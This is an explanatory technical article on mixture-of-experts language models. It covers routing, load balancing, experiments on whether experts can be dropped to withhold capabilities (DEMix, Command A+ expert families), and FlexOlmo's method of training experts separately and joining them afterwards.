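# Modular language models whose experts can be dropped or selected at inference time

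## Experts, routers and what it means to drop an expert

A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) is a language model whose feedforward layers each consist of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, use this design. Because the experts are separate blocks of weights, a developer can leave some out, either to fit a large model into less memory or to keep a hazardous capability away from some users. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) raises both possibilities, and gives biomedical knowledge as an example of something useful to most people but risky in the wrong hands. How well either works depends on what each expert has learned, which depends on how the layer routes text and how its developers trained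 it.

### Inside the layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The feedforward block then works on each token's vector separately, multiplying it by large matrices of weights with a simple nonlinear step in between. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each layer has one feedforward block, which processes every token.

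An MoE layer replaces that one block with N smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router to choose among them. The attention part stays as it was, and all tokens share it. OLMoE, a fully open model that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) present in *OLMoE*, has 64 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token. Its router is a single learned matrix that turns the token's vector x into one score per expert, r₁(x) to r_N(x). The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then picks the k experts with the largest weights, runs only those, and adds up their outputs in proportion:

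$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j(x)}}$$

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i(x) is its weight.

Models differ in how they weight the chosen experts, and the difference starts to matter once experts are missing. OLMoE uses the softmax weights unchanged, so the k weights add up to less than one. Other models renormalise, which means they divide the k weights by their sum so that they always add up to one. Four of the nine models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied renormalise.

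Six of the nine also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices and whose output the layer adds to the sum. A shared expert is meant to hold what all text needs, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts can learn narrower things. Designers disagree about whether this helps. Muennighoff and colleagues compared 32 routed experts, 4 of them active, with 31 routed experts, 3 of them active, plus one shared expert. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse, so they left it out. They attribute the result to the drop in possible expert combinations per layer, from 35,960 to 4,495. A shared expert also has to stay when other parts of the model are removed, because every token depends on it.

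### Why idle experts still take up memory

A model's total parameters are all the weights it holds, and its active parameters are those it uses on any one token. OLMoE has 6.9 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey, reports that Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active, about 3%. By Li's rule of thumb, the active count is the sum of the weights outside the experts, such as those of attention, all the weights in any shared experts, and a fraction k/N of the weights in the routed experts. The design is attractive because adding routed experts while k stays fixed raises the total but leaves the active count roughly the same.

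A model has to hold all its parameters in memory, even though it computes with only the active ones for each token. OLMoE therefore needs about as much computation as a dense model with one billion parameters, but as much memory as one with seven billion. The router chooses k experts separately for each token in each layer, so the next token may need different ones. When a server processes many tokens together, it needs every expert that any of them selects, and *MoE-Spec* (2026) points out that this can be nearly all of them. An expert that is idle now may be needed a fraction of a second later, so it normally stays in the graphics processor's memory.

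### How training shapes the experts

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a large body of text, 5.1 trillion tokens in OLMoE's case. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. OLMoE's developers post-trained it first on example instructions with good answers, then on preferences between answers. Developers normally post-train a model with every expert in place, so removing experts afterwards may also remove some of what the model learned in post-training.

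During MoE pretraining, an expert that the router never selects receives no training signal, so it does not improve and the router still does not select it. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this in a small test with eight experts. In the first layer, every token initially went to one expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, but the rest remained "dead weights" that took up memory without being used.

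The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training for uneven use:

$$L_{\text{LB}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

In this formula, f_i is the fraction of routing choices that went to expert i in a batch of text, and P_i is the average weight the router gave it. With four experts and one active per token, a perfectly even spread gives a loss of 1, and a collapse onto a single expert gives 4. Developers add the penalty to the ordinary prediction loss with a small multiplier, 0.01 in OLMoE. An alternative method replaces the penalty with a bias, which it adds to each expert's score before the top-k choice and adjusts according to how heavily the expert has been used (*$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, 2026).

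Load balancing helps the full model but makes it harder to drop experts. It pushes the router to use all experts about equally, which discourages it from leaving some idle on a given subject. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *ModuleFormer* that pruning experts from models trained this way is more likely to hurt performance for this reason. Muennighoff and colleagues, who used the load-balancing loss themselves, suspect that it may stop experts from specialising in particular kinds of data.

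### Four operations that are easy to confuse

All of the following involve "using fewer experts", and they have quite different effects.

In ordinary routing, which every MoE does, the router picks k experts for each token. It skips the others for that token only, and they stay in the model.

Active-expert reduction lowers k, so a model trained to run six experts per token might run four. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues describe this as a one-line configuration change in the common serving programs vLLM and llama.cpp. Running fewer experts can make the model faster because the processor reads fewer weights for each token, but every expert stays loaded and available to the router.

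Dropping an expert means deleting it from the deployed copy of the model, so no token can use it and it takes up no memory. Researchers often call this expert pruning. Experts in different layers are separate networks, so a developer who keeps a quarter of the experts has to choose which quarter to keep in each layer, usually by measuring which experts the model relies on for some task.

Switching off a labelled module also takes experts out of use, but the developer decided before training what the module would learn. If a module is trained only on medical papers, for example, nobody has to work out afterwards which experts matter for medicine. Switching it off doesn't necessarily save memory, because a company could keep it loaded for approved users and disable it for everyone else. The label also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model contains no medical knowledge.

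Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and runs the top two. For some token, the softmax gives them weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so A and B run. If the developer drops B, the router takes the softmax over the three remaining scores, which is the same as dividing each remaining weight by their sum, 0.70. A's weight rises to 0.57, C's to 0.29 and D's to 0.14, so A and C now run. Wang and colleagues use the same masking and renormalising to confine a token to a subset of experts.

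| | In memory | Experts that run | Their weights | Weights if the model also rescales the chosen experts to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routing, top 2 | A, B, C, D | A, B | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.57, 0.43 |
| Active-expert reduction to 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Expert B dropped, top 2 | A, C, D | A, C | 0.57, 0.29 | 0.67, 0.33 |

After active-expert reduction without rescaling, the experts' total weight falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so they contribute less to the layer's output. After B is dropped, the layer still runs two experts, but the token now goes to C, which the router had ranked third, instead of B. This changes little if C learned something similar to B. If B was the only expert that could handle this kind of token, the layer combines outputs from experts that can't handle it, and the weights still look normal.

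### What makes a model modular

Wang and colleagues define a modular MoE as one in which a subset of the experts can be used on their own for a particular domain, such as mathematics or law, and all the experts together still form a strong general-purpose model.

Either condition is fairly easy to meet alone. A collection of separate specialist models has useful subsets but is not a single good general model, and an ordinary MoE can be an excellent general model whose subsets are of little use. Wang and colleagues built EMO to meet both conditions by making all the tokens of a training document draw on one limited pool of experts. Earlier models mostly sacrificed some general performance or some of the usefulness of their subsets.

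### Earlier attempts

Jacobs and colleagues proposed combining a router with experts in 1991, and in those early systems every expert usually ran on every input. Li credits Shazeer and colleagues with making the idea practical in very large networks in 2017 by running only the top few experts for each input. This work aimed to increase capacity with little extra computation, not to make experts removable.

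Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) designed DEMix, introduced in *DEMix Layers*, partly so that experts could be dropped. They sorted their training text into eight domains by source, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each domain its own expert in every layer. Each document's domain label, rather than a learned router, determined which expert trained on it. To add a domain, they copied the most suitable existing expert and trained only the copy, so the new training could not degrade the older experts.

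Gururangan and colleagues removed a domain by switching off its expert, then measured the effect in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where higher is worse. In their smallest model, average perplexity on a domain rose from 18.2 to 28.5 without its expert. A model retrained from scratch without that domain scored 30.6, so switching off the expert produced most of the increase that retraining did. Removal was less complete for medical papers, where perplexity was 12.4 with the expert, 18.6 without it, and 21.9 for a model that had never trained on them. Some medical learning was probably stored elsewhere in the network. The researchers warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model forgets its domain, because all domains share the attention weights and the input embeddings. Perplexity is also a limited measure of forgetting, since a model can get worse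 at predicting medical prose and still answer a medical question.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) removed the sharing between experts by making each one a complete language model. Each expert starts as a copy of a common seed model and trains on its own domain, and the experts' predictions are combined at the end. Deleting an expert guarantees that its domain is gone, provided that the seed model was never trained on that domain. This condition matters in practice, since removing the relevant expert raised average perplexity by 9.4 points when the seed had been trained on all eight domains, but by 13.6 when it had been trained only on JavaScript code. The model with the JavaScript seed was also somewhat worse before any expert was removed, with a perplexity of 19.2 against 17.2.

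Another drawback of keeping separate models, as Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Branch-Train-MiX*, is that there is no single model to post-train. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then combined them with the original into one MoE. They kept the four feedforward blocks in each layer as separate experts and averaged the models' remaining weights. Further training on all the data taught a router to choose among the experts. The combined model averaged 47.9 across their benchmarks, against 43.4 for the best Branch-Train-Merge version.

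However, the experts' labels did not always match how the model used them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the router sent tokens mostly to the code and general experts. The code expert was nearly unused without load balancing, but became the dominant expert for both code and mathematics when load balancing was added. Removing the "mathematics" expert from such a model would therefore not remove its ability to do mathematics. FlexOlmo, a later model, also merges separately trained experts.

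Shen and colleagues designed ModuleFormer to work without labels. They replaced the usual balancing loss with one that spreads work evenly over a whole batch while pushing each token towards few modules. In fine-tuning, they instead used a loss that concentrates work on as few modules as possible. After fine-tuning on Python code, they counted how often each module ran and deleted the rarely used ones. They could remove 40 to 50% of the parameters without losing performance on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems.

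That number is encouraging, but it comes from a model fine-tuned and tested on one narrow task. Wang and colleagues object that ModuleFormer's evaluation compared it only with dense models. When they tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than a standard MoE and degraded badly once fewer than 40% of the experts remained.

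## Testing whether an existing model's experts can be removed

The designers of DEMix and ModuleFormer wanted removable parts from the start. Most developers train MoEs without that aim, but such a model might develop separable parts anyway, because its router sends different text to different experts. If it did, someone could drop its chemistry experts without retraining anything. Checking this takes four steps:

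1. Run text on the subject and on other subjects through the model, and record which experts the router picks in each layer.
2. Remove the experts that the subject uses most heavily. For a test, it is enough to set their router scores to minus infinity before the top-k choice, so that no token can reach them.
3. Measure how much worse the model becomes on that subject and on the others.
4. Put those experts back, remove an equal number of different ones, chosen at random or matched for how active they are, and measure again.

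The last two steps matter because removing any sizeable group of experts does some damage. If performance drops on everything else as well as chemistry, the removed experts were important but not specific to chemistry. If removing random experts would have hurt chemistry just as much, choosing experts from the routing records was no better than choosing them at random.

Researchers usually express the damage from removing experts in nats. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats and one of 5% gives 3.0. If removing experts raises the average loss by one nat, the probability the model gives the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7, and its perplexity rises by the same factor.

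### Why routing records are not enough

For each expert in OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues calculated the share of a domain's tokens for which that expert is among the eight chosen. Even routing would give each expert a share of 12.5%. One expert in the first layer processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, and many others ran far more or far less often than chance on particular kinds of text. Mixtral-8x7B, another open MoE, showed almost no such differences, which the researchers suspect is because its experts all started from the same dense model. They add that removing an expert with a share of 0% wouldn't affect that domain, which is true almost by definition. These shares don't measure the effect of removing an expert with a share of 5% or 60%.

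Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found a cleaner division between experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and in three other models. They looked for experts that run much more often on mathematics, medicine or non-English text than on general text. At a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert was both a language expert and a mathematics or medicine expert. Performance dropped sharply when they deactivated language experts in the early and late layers, or mathematics and medicine experts in the middle layers, but the models coped without many of the others. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) gives this division some further support, as it reports removing half of all experts with a negligible loss of translation quality.

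Routing records can also show different subjects relying on largely the same experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the routing weights within each of nine subject areas of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and listed the most heavily weighted experts for each area. In both OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lists for different areas overlapped by about 87% on average. The paper calls the recurring experts a "standing committee". This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Bandarkar and colleagues looked for the experts whose use differs most between subjects, and a model can have such experts as well as a standing committee. Wang, Xu and colleagues also normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, which may have inflated the overlap because multiple-choice questions tend to end alike whatever their subject.

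A more basic problem is that an expert can run often without mattering much. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert from OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often each one runs across the whole text. They then removed the top-ranked and bottom-ranked experts separately and compared how much each removal raised the loss on the next token. They tested four statistics at five layers in each model. In all 60 cases, the statistic failed to reliably predict which removal would raise the loss more.

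Redundancy probably explains much of this. When almost any removal is harmless, no statistic can identify the harmful ones. At the layers tested among the first ten of OLMoE's sixteen, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. At the last layer, removing two experts raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. However, each experiment changed only one layer at one token position. Dropping an expert from a deployed model affects every token, and a developer would normally drop experts from many layers at once, so small increases in loss could add up.

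*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain experts, which the router favours on some subject, from driver experts, whose router scores strongly affect the model's output when disturbed. In DeepSeek-MoE, turning down the domain experts lowered accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8% to 55.6%, and turning down the driver experts lowered it to 51.5%.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

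In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) carried out all four steps on Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere with 218 billion total and 25 billion active parameters. Each layer runs 8 of its 128 routed experts for each token, plus one shared expert, which the team left in place.

They defined six families of 16 experts each, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, by picking the experts that the router used disproportionately on each kind of text. They preregistered the families and their expected roles before removing any experts, so they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

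A family counted as a module if it met two conditions. Removing it had to hurt its own subject by more than the average effect of removing 16 random experts plus two standard deviations, and had to hurt every other subject at most a third as much as its own. The looser rule applied these conditions to the measured averages. The stricter rule used the unfavourable ends of 95% confidence intervals, so a family was less likely to pass by luck. The main results for languages come from Wikipedia articles that were not used to choose the families.

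| Family removed | Rise in loss on its own subject (nats) | Bar set by random removals | Largest rise on another subject | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | Pass | Fail |
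| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed both rules. Removing its family of experts raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Spanish and mathematics passed only the looser rule. The count of three passes under that rule is fragile, because Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009. Removing any family except general reasoning damaged its own subject more than removing random experts did, but in most cases the damage was not selective.

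The results also depended on the measure. Removing Spanish looked selective on a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia it also damaged Arabic. Removing the mathematics family did little harm to general reasoning when the team scored how well the model predicted correct solutions. When the model had to work out the answers itself, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on general reasoning. These tests were small, and the 16-point drop amounts to four problems out of 25.

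By contrast, removing the code family made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, by 1.29 nats, but did not change its score on 60 such problems. Sixty problems are too few to rule out a modest decline, but the mismatch between loss and score is another reason not to rely on loss or perplexity alone when withholding a capability.

The team ran these tests on a quantized copy of the model, which stores most expert weights in four bits each to save memory. Quantization could have blurred the differences between experts, so they repeated the removals on the original 16-bit version. Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule, with a rise of 1.81 nats. Spanish now narrowly failed the looser rule too.

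Even the Arabic family is not fully separable. Removing it raised the loss on English by 0.43 nats, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high, an increase few developers would accept in a product. The table also doesn't compare languages with skills, so it doesn't show how removing the Arabic family affects coding. The team did not test safety behaviour.

However, the test may have missed finer structure. Salomone and colleagues identify the experts in a family by number and mask them at every layer, so each family appears to consist of the same 16 numbers throughout the network. Experts with the same number in different layers are different networks, so families chosen layer by layer might separate better.

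Other models may also be more modular than Command A+. When the team applied its routing analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts for different languages overlapped far more with each other (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the experts for tasks (0.19). The corresponding figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40, but the comparison is rough because the team used different texts and categories. The Qwen3 result shows that the method can detect separate routing. However, these figures measure only routing overlap, so they don't establish that removing Qwen3's language experts would leave its other abilities intact.

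### Removing one expert and forcing others to run

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested a much smaller removal. They identified the experts that the model most often selects for tokens about a concept, such as religion. On prompts where the model selected one of these experts by itself, they removed that expert at one layer and compared the effect with removing a matched expert not linked to the concept.

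The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than in the comparison, but the confidence interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so there may have been no real difference. With a comparison expert whose output was of similar size, the gap shrank to 0.09 points. A test with clock times also found no reliable difference, though the model already gave those answers a probability of 99.98% and had little room to get worse. The researchers call the result inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert, which would fit the redundancy that Engmann and colleagues measured.

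The same study reports large effects from forcing experts to run. While Qwen3-30B-A3B was completing Python code after a colon, the researchers raised the router scores of the experts that normally handle the colon in clock times. The share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% when they promoted random experts. This kind of test can show that an expert is able to influence the output, but not that the model needs it, because other experts may be able to do the same job.

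Single experts can matter more in unusual designs. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) disabled one expert in a model with a specially designed router. On a prompt about a patient diagnosed with a serious illness, the probability that the next word was "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This large drop concerns only one word after one prompt, and the model still had other medical words available.

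### What the experts specialise in

These mixed results would make more sense if experts don't specialise by subject. In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) found that experts in a multilingual model specialised in things like numbers, conjunctions and proper names, and handled English, Japanese, French and Chinese alike. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that routing depended mostly on the token's identity, regardless of context.

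*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) offers a more general explanation. The router computes its scores directly from a token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. The vector reflects everything the model has computed about the token, including its grammar and what might come next. Subject matter therefore affects routing only as far as it shapes the vector. Tokens with quite different vectors can also go to the same experts.

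Solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems show how hard the resulting patterns of expert use are to interpret. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than the overlap between one model's solutions to two different problems. The problem's mathematics evidently did not determine which experts ran.

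This argument explains where routing patterns come from, but it doesn't rule out removable experts. Medical text has its own typical vectors, so it could still have its own experts. In the same paper, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, choosing those that ran most often on a single paragraph. Loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, even on unrelated topics. It rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, which needed experts that the prompts had hardly used. Recording routing only on prompts could therefore lead to removing experts that the model needs for its replies. The researchers did not find the same collapse onto a few experts in ERNIE-4.5, which lacks gpt-oss's structured reasoning, so the risk probably varies between models.

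Other researchers do find that experts specialise, but in narrower tasks than "biology" or "law". *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to describe the text on which each expert contributes most. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in an earlier layer raises the scores of words used in patents and legal documents. To check the descriptions, the researchers wrote sentences in which a given expert should raise the score of a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. OLMoE runs only eight experts at a time in each layer, so this result mainly confirms that the router picked the right expert. This kind of measurement shows where a word's score came from, but does not show whether the remaining experts would have supplied it if that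 expert had been removed.

A single expert may also serve several unrelated functions. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) broke the model's internal vectors down into recognisable features, found the 20 that best predict when each expert runs, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In the OLMoE layer examined, each expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 groups on average, compared with one if the expert handled a single topic and about 17 if the features were random. Removing an expert because it helps with medicine would therefore probably also remove its unrelated functions.

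Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile much of this by examining individual neurons within the experts. In six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each domain of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. The top neurons therefore clearly depend on the domain, and disabling them confirmed that the model relies on them.

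A domain's top neurons cluster in certain experts, but those experts also contain neurons that serve other domains. On average, only 28 to 40% of a domain's top neurons belonged to that domain alone. This would explain how removing a family of experts from Command A+ could seriously harm performance on that family's subject and also harm performance on others.

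## Training experts separately and joining them afterwards

In a model trained the ordinary way, any document can affect any weight, so few experts specialize in a single subject. A developer can try to prevent this by choosing each expert's data before training. DEMix did that, but its domains still shared attention weights. Branch-Train-Merge kept the domains apart but produced several models. Branch-Train-MiX produced a single model but had to train it on all the data together. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents FlexOlmo, a single MoE whose developers never have to combine the experts' training data.

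Shi and colleagues were thinking of data owners who can't hand over their data, such as hospitals and financial firms. They also wanted developers to be able to decide later which data a model draws on for each use. For instance, toxic text can help a model classify toxic comments in a research setting, but a developer may not want its influence in a product for the general public. They therefore required that nobody should need access to all the datasets, and that removing an expert should completely remove the data it was trained on from the model.

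### The procedure

In FlexOlmo, every data owner starts from the same public model, a dense model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each owner turns a copy of it into a small MoE with two experts per layer, both initially copies of the public model's feedforward block. The owner freezes one of them, the public expert, along with the attention weights and everything else inherited from the public model. The owner then trains only the other expert and its part of the router on their own data for 50 billion tokens.

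Each new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen expert and to pass its output to the same frozen attention layers, so experts from different owners should work together even though they have never run together. When owners instead continue training whole models on their own data, the models diverge and become hard to merge.

The router is harder to train in pieces, because it normally learns by comparing all the experts on all the data. However, its matrix has one row per expert, and an expert's score for a token is the dot product of that row with the token's vector x. Each owner can therefore train one row, and the joined router is a stack of them:

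$$W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{d \in S_i} E(d) \ \text{ at the start of training}$$

Here S_i is a sample of 1,000 documents from owner i's data, and E is GritLM-7B, an existing model that turns a document into a vector representing its content. For example, the row for mathematics starts as the average vector of mathematical documents. The owner then trains r_i along with the expert and keeps r_pub, the public expert's row, frozen.

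This training only teaches a row to tell the owner's data from what the public expert should handle. The mathematics row is never compared with the code row, so it might give high scores to code as well. To reduce such overlaps, Shi and colleagues add a negative bias b_i to each owner's expert, which then beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

Suppose a token scores 2.3 for the mathematics expert and 2.0 for the public expert. A bias of −0.5 lowers the mathematics score to 1.8, so the public expert is chosen. The mathematics expert is now chosen only when its original score is more than 0.5 above the public expert's, which should confine it to text that closely resembles its own data.

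Joining the experts then takes no further training. The developer places them side by side in each layer and stacks their rows. To drop an expert, the developer deletes its weights and its row.

An optional last step tunes the joined router on public data. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish their documents from public ones, then uses it to find the public documents that look most like their own. These documents serve as proxy data and amount to far less than 1% of the size of the owner's dataset. The team tuned all the router's rows on a total of 5 billion tokens of proxy data and general public text.

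### What fails without each step

Shi and colleagues tested the steps on a smaller version with four experts: public, mathematics, code and educational text. The average covers 24 tasks.

| Version | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, with router tuning | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| No router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| No router tuning or bias | 45.8 | 50.0 | 17.6 |
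| No router tuning, bias or document embeddings | 44.4 | 44.9 | 16.6 |
| No coordinated training beside the frozen public expert | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |

Coordinated training matters most by far. Without it, the joined model scores barely above the public model's 36.9 and loses most of its mathematical ability, even though it includes an expert trained on mathematics.

Starting the router's rows from document embeddings matters too. Rows that started from random values ended up very similar to each other, which makes it hard for the router to tell the experts apart. Taking the embeddings from the public model instead of GritLM lowered the average score from 46.7 to 43.5 and halved the code score.

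The evidence that the bias helps is weaker. Removing it lowered the average by 0.9 points but raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 43.4 to 45.5. Router tuning added 1.1 points on average but slightly lowered the mathematics and code scores. The team used only 100 questions per subtask in this trial, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

### Results with eight experts

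The full FlexOlmo adds seven experts to the public one, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Their training datasets are realistic stand-ins for closed data rather than private collections from seven organisations. The model has 37 billion parameters but uses 20 billion for each token, because it runs four of its eight experts at a time.

FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. None of the seven specialists beat the public model's average when tested alone, because each had lost general ability. The code specialist, for example, averaged 40.5 on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 68.7 for the public model. Joining the experts recovered the lost ability, and FlexOlmo averaged 70.8 on the same tests.

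Just over half of the total improvement comes from mathematics, which rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, which rose from 1.1 to 17.2. The other nine scores in the average rose by a mean of about 6 points. FlexOlmo uses nearly three times as many active parameters as the public model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the extra data.

The paper's headline figure is a 41% improvement over the public model, but Shi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is 24%, and the rise from 36.9 to 47.8 in the four-expert trial is 30%. Averaging the percentage gains on the eleven scores gives 189%, because the code score started so close to zero. The change in the average, 10 points or 24%, is the safer figure.

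The team also applied the method to a stronger model, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and added mathematics and code experts. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a dense model that continued from the same starting point with equal training compute. FlexOlmo needed about 2.5 times as much computation to run.

### Other ways to combine the same data

The four-expert trial also compared FlexOlmo with several existing methods:

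| Method | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Model soup, equal weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Model soup, weighted by prompt | 42.2 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| Prompt-based routing, Llama as classifier | 40.0 | 21.5 | 17.3 |
| Prompt-based routing, OLMo as classifier | 40.8 | 41.5 | 20.7 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, joint training on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
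| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Unrestricted MoE, same training compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Unrestricted MoE, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

A model soup is a single model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. Averaging works poorly when the models' weights have diverged far from each other, as tends to happen when the models are trained on unrelated datasets.

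Prompt-based routing keeps the models separate and uses another language model to classify each question, which then goes to one specialist. Performance depends heavily on the classifier. With the same specialists, the system scored 41.5 on mathematics when OLMo classified the questions and 21.5 when Llama did.

Branch-Train-Merge decides how much each model's predictions count by measuring how well that model predicts the prompt:

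$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{-L_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j(x)/\tau}}$$

L_i(x) is model i's loss on the prompt x, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the best predictor dominates. A developer can also keep only the k models with the largest weights and rescale those weights to sum to one. This was the strongest of the earlier methods, and it beat FlexOlmo on code. It scored only 21.2 on mathematics, although the mathematics specialist alone scores 50.4. How well a model predicts a problem's wording is evidently a poor guide to whether it can solve the problem. FlexOlmo can instead choose different experts for each token and layer, which Shi and colleagues consider the main reason for its advantage.

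The comparison is less fair to Branch-Train-MiX, which relies on a final round of joint training. Shi and colleagues ruled out combining the closed data, so they did this stage on public text only. The score of 40.0 shows that the method depends on shared data, but it doesn't show that the method is weak when such data is available.

Comparing FlexOlmo with the unrestricted MoEs shows how much keeping the data apart hurts performance. FlexOlmo beat the unrestricted MoE trained with the same compute by 1.5 points, but that model saw only half the data. The unrestricted MoE that saw all the data, with twice the compute, beat FlexOlmo by 3.7 points. That gap is about a third of FlexOlmo's whole gain over the public model, though Shi and colleagues describe FlexOlmo as slightly behind. Part of the gap may come from the extra compute.

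### Why dropping an expert removes its data exactly

In FlexOlmo without router tuning, owner i's data affects only expert i and its row in the router. The owner froze everything else during training, and the other owners trained their experts without seeing that data. If a developer deletes expert i and its row, the remaining weights are identical to what they would have been if owner i had never taken part, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how much of the data's influence remains.

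The optional router tuning weakens this argument. It adjusts all the rows together while every expert is present, using proxy documents that resemble each owner's data. After an expert is deleted, the remaining rows are therefore still slightly influenced by it. A developer who needs exact removal can skip the tuning, which lowers the full model's score by about one point (from 52.4 to 51.3), or repeat it without the departing owner's expert and proxy data.

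Shi and colleagues tested removal by dropping the news expert. The model became worse at continuing news articles, and its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. This result is much cleaner than that of removing whole families of experts from Command A+, but it comes from removing only one subject.

FlexOlmo also had little news-writing ability to lose, because the public model, trained on web text with news articles filtered out, already scored 76.0 on the news task, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Dropping the news expert removes the influence of the news dataset, but most of the ability to write news remains. Dropping the math expert would probably have a larger effect because the public model scores only 8.2 on math, though the educational text expert, which scores 13.6 alone, might preserve some ability.

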